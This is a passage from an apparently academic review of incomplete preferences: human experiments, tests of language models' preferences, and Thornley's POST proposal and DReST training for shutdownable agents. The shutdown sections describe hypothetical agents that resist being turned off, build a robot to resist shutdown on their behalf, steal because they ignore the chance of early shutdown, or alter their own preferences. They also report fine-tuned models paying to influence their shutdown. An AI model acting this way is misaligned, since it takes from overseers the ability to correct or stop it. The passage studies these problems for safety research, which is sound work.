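Subjects identified the larger shape about equally often in both rounds, so a record of their bets would show little difference. But they tended to treat the squares as tied and the rectangles as shapes they could not rank. Rectangles, like careers, are hard to compare because they differ in more than one respect.

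The experiment does not fully isolate completeness. A failing answer could also come from someone whose preferences are complete but violate convexity or a weak form of transitivity. The results also concern uncertain beliefs, so they do not show that people have incomplete preferences between outcomes they fully understand, such as two careers.

The results from Halevy and colleagues suggest that people can lack completeness and keep linearity. They adapted a model by Bewley in which a person has a set of probabilities and prefers one bet to another only if it is better under every probability in the set. The model drops completeness but keeps independence. If someone's range for the left shape is 30 to 60 per cent, the model predicts a range of 40 to 70 per cent for the right, so the four endpoints average 50. In 51 per cent of the rounds with a range, the average fell between 49 and 51.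 The usual complete models of caution about unknown odds require the two upper endpoints to add up to no more than 100 per cent, but the average total was 126 per cent. Halevy and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test Bewley's model, but giving up completeness fits these answers better than giving up independence.

### Portfolios with unknown odds

Other experiments test whether any utility function fits a person's choices. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people in an earlier experiment by Ahn and colleagues. Each person repeatedly divided a budget among three securities at varying prices. Each security paid out in one of three states of the world. The second state had a known probability of one-third, while the probabilities of the other two were unknown.

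Dembo and colleagues test completeness jointly with transitivity, not separately, by checking whether a person's choices contradict one another. Since hardly anyone is perfectly consistent, they give each person a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means that the contradictions disappear if every budget is shrunk to 90 per cent. The same method gives lower scores for stricter theories, such as expected utility. The method is nonparametric, so it assumes no particular formula for utility.

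A gap in someone's preferences could show up in this test only as contradictory choices. A person who chooses C over A+ on one occasion and A over C on another would get a lower score, but so would a person who makes mistakes. Someone who has gaps but always fills them by the same habit would get a perfect score.

Only 20 people were perfectly consistent with some utility function, and nobody was perfectly consistent with expected utility. With equal probabilities for the three states, 28.6 per cent of people scored above 0.9 for consistency with expected utility, compared with 68.2 per cent for the broadest class of theories that allow for caution about unknown odds. Scores for expected utility were about the same in a matching experiment with known probabilities. Unknown odds therefore did not make people less consistent with expected utility, but they did allow other theories to improve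 more on its fit.

These other theories involve nonlinear preferences rather than incomplete ones. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued that people avoid bets with unknown odds. Suppose someone always buys more of the second security than of any other, even when the first is cheaper in one budget and the third is cheaper in another. An expected utility maximiser would do this in the first budget only if the first state had a probability below one-third, and in the other budget only if the third state did. The probabilities of those two states add up to two-thirds, so they cannot both be below one-third. A complete and transitive ranking can still fit both choices, so a violation of expected utility is not, by itself, evidence of incompleteness. Halevy and colleagues could find such evidence because their subjects could mark a range, which a person choosing a portfolio cannot do.

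### Decisiveness as a measure of completeness

Researchers have since tested whether language models satisfy the same axioms. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they averaged over both orders of the options.

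Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by the average confidence with which a model picks one outcome over the other. Larger models were more confident, which they interpret as "a form of emerging completeness". But this measure can't distinguish an unranked pair from a tie or a preference. A model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would get the lowest possible score, even though its preferences would be complete, because completeness allows ties. A model that settled unranked pairs by a fixed rule could get a high score.

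The clearest example is a choice between $3,000 and a car. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, which Mazeika and colleagues read as indifference. The model chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Its answers therefore depend on the amount, but changes this large could produce a clear preference whether the model was originally indifferent or had a preferential gap. The sweetening test needs a small change to distinguish the two. If the model still answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,100 or the car, while reliably choosing $3,100 over $3,000, that would be evidence of a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a utility function fit better when they averaged over the two orders, but averaging records a preferential gap as indifference.

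To fit the utilities, they gave each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This model predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Preference cycles also became rarer with size, falling below 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest.

However, because each option has its own variance, the formula can produce choices that look like a gap in preferences. Suppose A, A+ and C have means of 0, 1 and 0.5, and standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 5. The formula predicts that the agent chooses A+ over A 99 per cent of the time, and chooses A+ over C and C over A 54 per cent of the time each. This is nearly the pattern that counts as incomparability in the sweetening test, even though every career has a single mean utility. A good fit therefore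 doesn't show that preferences are complete.

This matters for the study's best-known results, which are exchange rates between goods. Mazeika and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Their method produces a single rate even if the model's preferences don't determine one. If the model did not rank some of these trades, a range of rates would describe its preferences accurately, like the range for u(M) in the earlier example.

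Mazeika and colleagues also tested linearity more directly. They fitted a utility to each lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models, even when the odds were implicit, as when the lottery was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and the outcomes were wins by individual candidates. This is good evidence that more capable models come closer to linearity, but the average error could be small even if there are systematic violations like those in the Allais choices. A model that satisfies expected utility can also fail the test, because the fitted utilities depend on how often the model picks each outcome, which need not match its attitude to risk.

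### Valid answers as a measure of completeness

Buchanan and Foster define completeness differently, as the probability that a model replies with one of the labels it was offered. They asked models to choose between portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and to reply with one label. Where they could read a model's internal scores for each possible reply, they calculated this probability exactly. For the other models, they used the share of valid answers.

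Eight of the twelve models scored at least 0.996 out of 1 for completeness on this measure, and the lowest, Llama 3.1 (70B), scored 0.758. But the measure only records whether a model answers in the required form. A model that picked "A" or "B" at random would score 1, while a model with a complete ranking would score less if it began its replies with some other word. An answer such as "neither" would lower the score but would be indistinguishable from a formatting error. The measure therefore cannot identify incomparability, and the high scores are not evidence against it.

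Another of Buchanan and Foster's measures, "independence", is also easy to misread. It refers to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding a clearly worse third portfolio should not change the odds of choosing between the first two. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. These are serious violations, but they involve larger menus rather than mixtures of lotteries, so they don't bear on the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom.

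The study also fits a utility function to the choices. A portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has utility μ − β(σ² + μ²), where a positive β means aversion to risk. Since σ² + μ² is the expected squared return, this utility is the expected value of x − βx² for a return of x, and is linear in probabilities. All twelve models had a positive β, and the formula accounted for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in internal scores for the seven models whose scores Buchanan and Foster could read. But Buchanan and Foster assumed linearity to estimate β. The models received only averages and standard deviations, so they never had to compare two lotteries with their mixtures.

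### An answer for ties but not for gaps

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Its overall score is the proportion of decisions that satisfy these axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored consistently higher than those that did not.

Their sample prompts allow the answers "A", "B" and "Indifferent". This lets a model report a tie, which Mazeika and colleagues' prompt did not, but a model with a gap still has no accurate answer. If it answers "Indifferent" wherever it has a gap, its answers look like intransitive ties, as in the earlier careers example, so a gap could be mistaken for a failure of transitivity in a model that seems to satisfy completeness.

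In one of their examples, they asked a small model, Qwen-3-8B, to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the comparison is hard to settle without an interest rate, then answered "Indifferent". That seems more like missing information than a tie. Written reasoning is not a reliable guide, though. In another example, the same model had to choose between $20 (A) and $30 (B), without the emotional steering that the study also examines. Its reasoning ended by recommending "Indifferent", on the grounds that an AI cannot receive money, but it then answered "B".

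Tak and colleagues estimated how much weight a related model, Qwen-3-4B, gives to stated probabilities. When it reasoned before choosing, the weights were close to the probabilities, and it usually chose the gamble with the higher expected payout. This supports linearity for simple gambles over money. But a model can pass such a test by calculating expected payouts, which it cannot do when choosing between two careers. Qwen-3-4B also strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones.

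### Models reasoning about incomplete preferences

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested how four models handle gaps in someone else's preferences. They gave the models lists of preferences and asked what followed from them. In some cases, the correct answer was that the information did not settle the question. The models did much worse on these cases than on matching questions with a definite answer, and in several settings their accuracy fell almost to zero. These results measure reasoning about the preferences the models were given and are not evidence about the models' own preferences.

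In one task, the models received a person's ranking of single items and had to compare two bundles. Suppose one bundle contains the person's first and tenth choices, and the other contains their second and third. Neither bundle is at least as good as the other item by item, so the person could prefer either one. All four models almost always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had twenty. They rarely stated that this was an assumption, and giving them credit when they did barely changed the results.

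Another task gave the models a partial order as a list of comparisons. To answer correctly, a model had to check whether a chain of comparisons linked two items. When no chain existed, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often either rejected the input as faulty or gave a definite answer anyway, for example by counting how many items each one beat. An assistant that gave such answers would add preferences that its user does not have. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call items incomparable when a chain did exist. An assistant with this fault would overlook preferences that follow from what the user said.

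Hosseini and colleagues then added "there is not enough information to decide" to a list of possible answers. This helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise incomparable pairs, but led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer when the data did settle the question. A test of a model's own preferences that lets it decline to choose could have the same problem, so it would need to include pairs that the model clearly ranks, such as A+ and A, to check that the model does not decline those too.

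## Shutdown and agents with incomplete preferences

Researchers can look for preference gaps in existing models, but designers could also try to train them in. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes this as a solution to the shutdown problem, which is how to build capable AI agents that do not resist being turned off. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on, so it has a reason to resist. Thornley wants an agent that is neutral about when it shuts down, and argues that this requires incomplete preferences.

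### Why completeness is an obstacle

A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent until it shuts down. Suppose an agent with complete preferences works to make money, and is indifferent between a trajectory where it shuts down today with $5 earned and one where it shuts down tomorrow with $8 earned. If tomorrow's total rises to $9, the agent prefers to run until tomorrow, by the argument behind the sweetening test, and may try to stop people from turning it off. If today's total rises to $6 instead, the agent prefers to shut down today, and may try to bring that about. It is neutral about when it shuts down only if it is exactly indifferent between the two trajectories, and any small change to either total ends that indifference.

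Thornley's 2024 theorem extends the point to risky choices. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes it, the agent can either interfere with a shutdown button or leave it alone, in which case someone presses it with some probability. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on what else is available, and that higher chances of preferred lotteries are better. It also assumes a weakened form of independence and that the agent uses backward induction. Under these assumptions, the agent acts on its preference between what follows if someone presses the button and what follows if nobody does. If it expects to do more good by staying on, it will prevent shutdown.

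*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) points out that this theorem and an earlier one by Soares and colleagues (2015) also require completeness. Without completeness, an agent can have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, and still have none after either is improved.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

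Thornley calls his condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts.

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

In the simplest case, the agent's preferences form a separate chain for each length of trajectory, with no rankings between chains. These gaps are wider than those in the careers example, where tripling the lawyer's pay might make someone prefer law to music. No improvement to a long trajectory makes this agent prefer it to a short one. POST also places almost no constraints on the ranking within each length, and Thornley's argument is meant to work even for an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

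Outside training, agents choose between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. He wants the agent to have preferences only between same-length lotteries. If two lotteries have no length in common, the lack of preference follows from POST and Negative Dominance, because the agent prefers no outcome of either to any outcome of the other. Lotteries that share only some lengths may contain outcomes that the agent does rank, so Thornley covers them with two more conditions, Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness. The design therefore relies on a disputed principle, since many defenders of independence would give up Negative Dominance.

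Thornley argues that an agent choosing at random between lengths need not resist shutdown half the time. He reasons that a competent agent gives some probability to every length whatever it does, because if it gave a length zero probability, no evidence could ever change its mind. Allowing shutdown and resisting it are therefore same-length lotteries, and the agent can prefer one of them.

### The derivation of neutrality

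POST and independence alone do not make the agent prefer to allow shutdown. As with law and music, stochastic dominance ranks two lotteries only if each trajectory length has the same probability in both. Resisting shutdown changes those probabilities, so stochastic dominance does not rank it against allowing shutdown.

Thornley therefore adds a condition about paying to shift probability. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours, you would not pay the seller a dollar to make one of them more likely. Formally, let X be a mixture of lotteries X₁, …, Xₙ, between which the agent has no preferences, and let Y be a mixture of Y₁, …, Yₙ. The proportions are all above zero but may differ between X and Y. If every Xᵢ is at least as good as Yᵢ, and at least one Xᵢ is better than its Yᵢ, the agent prefers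 X to Y.

Neutrality follows in three steps.

1. Take two same-length lotteries X and Y, and split each by length, so that X₁ is what X gives if the agent shuts down at the first possible time, and so on.
2. X₁, …, Xₙ have no lengths in common, so the agent has no preference between any of them.
3. If X is at least as good as Y conditional on every length, and better conditional on at least one, the costly-shifts condition makes the agent prefer X.

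Thornley's example is an agent that wants paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a long trajectory much more likely.

| | Short trajectory | Long trajectory | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because that gives it one more paperclip at either length.

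This looks like a familiar mistake. Suppose a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether the windscreen ends up intact or smashed, you would rather not have paid, but you should pay if paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley answers that the argument for paying depends on you preferring an intact windscreen and a $10 loss to a smashed windscreen and no loss. The neutral agent has no matching preference for a long trajectory with two paperclips over a short trajectory with one.

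The costly-shifts condition is easy to accept when the flavours are tied, but it is a substantial assumption when they are unranked. If a set of utility functions represents your preferences, at least one of them ranks mint above pistachio. For a small enough payment, paying to make mint more likely has higher utility on that function, so you do not rank paying against not paying. Thornley defends the condition by arguing that it would be strange to let the wheel decide on Monday, when you could pick a flavour yourself, and then pay to bias it on Tuesday. This is a good reason to expect a sensible agent to satisfy the condition, but the condition departs from the multi-utility theory.

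Showing that a neutral agent won't resist shutdown takes two more assumptions. The agent must never choose an option if it prefers another available one, and resisting must always have some downside for it. Thornley thinks resistance nearly always does, because it uses resources that the agent could use for its goal. One exception is a paperclip factory that happens to stand on the only off switch, since the agent used no resources to resist. Having several switches solves this problem.

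Another exception arises if surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful. If the agent then expects ten paperclips at the second step of a long trajectory, resisting is better if the trajectory is long and worse if it is short, so neutrality no longer determines the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting.

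### Comparing gains at different lengths

A useful agent must also make long-term investments. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if the trajectory is short and the second if it is long, so neutrality does not rank them.

To settle such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms over lotteries whose trajectories all have the same length. Each length then has its own vNM utility function, with an arbitrary unit. Training can put these units on a common scale by making the agent indifferent between two gambles. Early gives an even chance of a short trajectory worth $1 or a long one worth nothing. Late gives an even chance of a short trajectory worth nothing or a long one worth $1. If the agent is indifferent, a dollar adds as much utility at one length as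 at the other, so by training for this indifference the designer in effect chooses weights for the utility functions.

Thornley derives Neutrality+ from these assumptions. Under Neutrality+, the agent works out a lottery's expected utility conditional on each length, adds up the results and prefers the lottery with the higher sum. The investment scores 0 + 3 = 3 and the immediate dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent prefers the investment.

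1. Take an even chance of a short trajectory worth 0 or a long one worth 2.5. The investment is as good at the short length and better at the long one, so by neutrality the agent prefers the investment.
2. Move 1.2 units from the long trajectory to the short one, which leaves 1.2 and 1.3. The common scale makes the agent indifferent to this change.
3. The new lottery is better than the immediate dollar at both lengths, so by neutrality the agent prefers the new lottery.
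4. By transitivity, the agent prefers the investment to the immediate dollar.

With more than two lengths, step 2 has to leave the other lengths alone, which calls for some form of independence.

### Where linearity fails

Let s and l be a lottery's chances of a short and a long trajectory. Let S be the sum of probability times utility over its short trajectories, and L the same sum over its long ones. Expected utility would be S + L, but under Neutrality+ the score is

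S/s + L/l.

Mixing two lotteries averages S, L, s and l but does not generally average the two ratios, so the score is not linear in the probabilities. A counterexample from Thornley shows that no linear function gives the same ranking, which the score's nonlinearity alone would not establish. Lottery r in this table gives, with certainty, a long trajectory worth 1.

| | Chance of a short trajectory | Average utility if short | Average utility if long |
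|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.8 | 1 | 6 |
| q | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| half p, half r | 0.4 | 1 | 1.83 |
| half q, half r | 0.1 | 1 | 2.78 |

The agent prefers p to q, but when each is mixed with r, it prefers the mixture containing q. Because p seldom leads to a long trajectory, r supplies five-sixths of the long trajectories in the mixture with p, compared with five-ninths in the mixture with q. Mixing reverses a strict preference, so neither a single vNM utility function nor a set of them can represent this agent.

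If two lotteries give each length the same chance, s and l are the same for both, and the score is linear across their mixtures. The condition that replaces independence, which Thornley calls Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, applies only to such pairs. Under this condition, if p and q give each length the same chance, the agent is indifferent between them if and only if it is indifferent between their mixtures with any third lottery r in the same proportion.

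As worded, even this condition conflicts with Neutrality+. The agent is indifferent between Early and Late. If each is mixed half and half with a short trajectory worth nothing, Early's mixture scores 1/3, because a third of its short trajectories are worth $1 and its long ones are worth nothing. Late's mixture scores 1, because its short trajectories are worth nothing and its long ones are all worth $1. Neutrality+ therefore requires the agent to prefer Late's mixture, while the condition requires indifference. The derivation still holds, because it needs the condition only when r contains none of the lengths in p and q, and mixing then leaves the averages at those lengths unchanged.

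Under Neutrality+, agents rank almost any two same-length lotteries, and Thornley expects them to face only same-length lotteries once deployed. He concludes that their preferences will be complete over the options they have. The gaps in their preferences appear in training, in choices between different lengths, and serve to make the agents later ignore the probability of each length. Once deployed, these agents therefore violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom rather than completeness.

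Ignoring the chance of early shutdown can make the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn a further $100 if it keeps running. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent. The agent steals, because doing so gets it an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley accepts this drawback, arguing that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law.

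Because its preferences violate independence, the agent also has a reason to commit itself in advance. Suppose a coin toss will lead either to r or to a choice between p and q. If the agent faces the choice, it will take p, which makes early shutdown likely, but before the toss it would rather commit to q. In a similar example from Thornley, the agent builds a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf. He replies that such commitments use up resources, which counts against making them.

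### Training agents to choose at random between lengths

Thornley and his co-authors define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers x to y if it would always choose x over y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. POST therefore requires an agent to choose at random between trajectory lengths but reliably choose the best trajectory of whichever length it picks.

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids. In their main example, the agent has four moves by default, and stepping on a "shutdown-delay button" gives it four more. The agent can reach the most valuable coin, worth 3, only after pressing the button, and the best alternative is worth 2.

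The training method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), groups runs through the same grid into a series. In run i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is 0.9, a is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect at that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of lengths with better coins. The first factor rewards the agent for choosing lengths that it has chosen less often. If the first ten runs were all long, this factor is 0.59 for another long run and 1.69 for a short one. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot simply alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward gives each length an equal chance and collects as much as possible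 at each.

They trained ten agents this way and ten others with a default reward equal to the value of each coin. "Neutrality" is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even split. "Usefulness" is the expected share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
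|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The default agents almost always pressed the button, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. The DReST agents became useful about as quickly as the default agents, because each run trains both qualities at once.

Designers of more capable agents may not know m, so Thornley and colleagues repeated the training without dividing by it, in a grid with one coin worth 1 and another whose value they varied. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth anything from 0.1 to 10. This is a low threshold, since an agent that picks one length 89 per cent of the time has a neutrality of 0.5.

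In a follow-up paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with unfamiliar designs. The DReST agents scored 0.75 (PPO) and 0.77 (A2C) for neutrality. They scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, 11 and 18 per cent higher than default agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. They also fine-tuned a language model on 400 written descriptions of similar choices, and it scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness in testing.

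These tests concern choices between sure trajectories, but whether an agent resists shutdown depends on whether it will pay to change the chances of shutdown. A summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a test of this on two fine-tuned models, which the paper identifies as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training had not covered such choices. Before DReST training, Qwen's mean probability of paying to influence shutdown was 0.62 and Llama's was 0.42. Afterwards, Qwen's was 0.30 and Llama's was 0.23. The share of prompts for which paying was the most likely response fell from more than half to 1 per cent or less. These are large improvements, but a neutral agent would never pay, and a mean probability of 0.30 is still far from that.

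### Would agents acquire these preferences and keep them?

Training might fail to produce neutrality for the same reasons it might fail to produce good goals. Designers can reward the wrong behaviour, and even when they don't, agents can learn the wrong lesson. Thornley and colleagues reply that both problems are worse for complex targets, and that neutrality is a simple one. Results on unfamiliar grids partly support this reply, but small grids and short prompts differ greatly from the open-ended work that makes shutdown a concern.

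Even if the training works, an agent that chooses randomly between lengths may be indifferent between them rather than find them incomparable. Thornley uses the sweetening test to distinguish the two, and the experiments partly address the question. An agent that values coins could not be indifferent between lengths in many grids with different coins, so fairly high neutrality across the test grids is evidence against indifference.

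A complete preference for variety is harder to exclude. Over a series of runs, the DReST reward is highest for an even mix of trajectory lengths. An agent that came to value the mix itself would also choose at random, and it might later give something up to delay a shutdown and restore the balance. Thornley can reply that he uses "preference" only as shorthand for behaviour, and that training will discourage agents from making sacrifices to control what they otherwise leave to chance. Tests of whether agents make such sacrifices are therefore more important than the neutrality scores.

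The remaining worry is that the agent will complete its preferences, either through something like the contracts between subagents or to avoid money pumps. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid the money pump for completeness by making a plan and sticking to it. This reply does not work for agents that violate independence, because an agent that escaped Gustafsson's money pump for independence by sticking to a plan would have to act against its later preferences.

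Thornley acknowledges that this threat could lead neutral agents to change their preferences. An agent that came to prefer q to p would resist shutdown whenever resisting gave it q and allowing shutdown gave it p. He replies that modifying their own preferences will be difficult for agents and take resources. He expects neutral agents to do it in the way that takes the fewest resources, which probably wouldn't involve hiding the change, so people could notice and shut them down. That is plausible while people are watching closely, but it means the agent's preferences alone do not guarantee shutdown.
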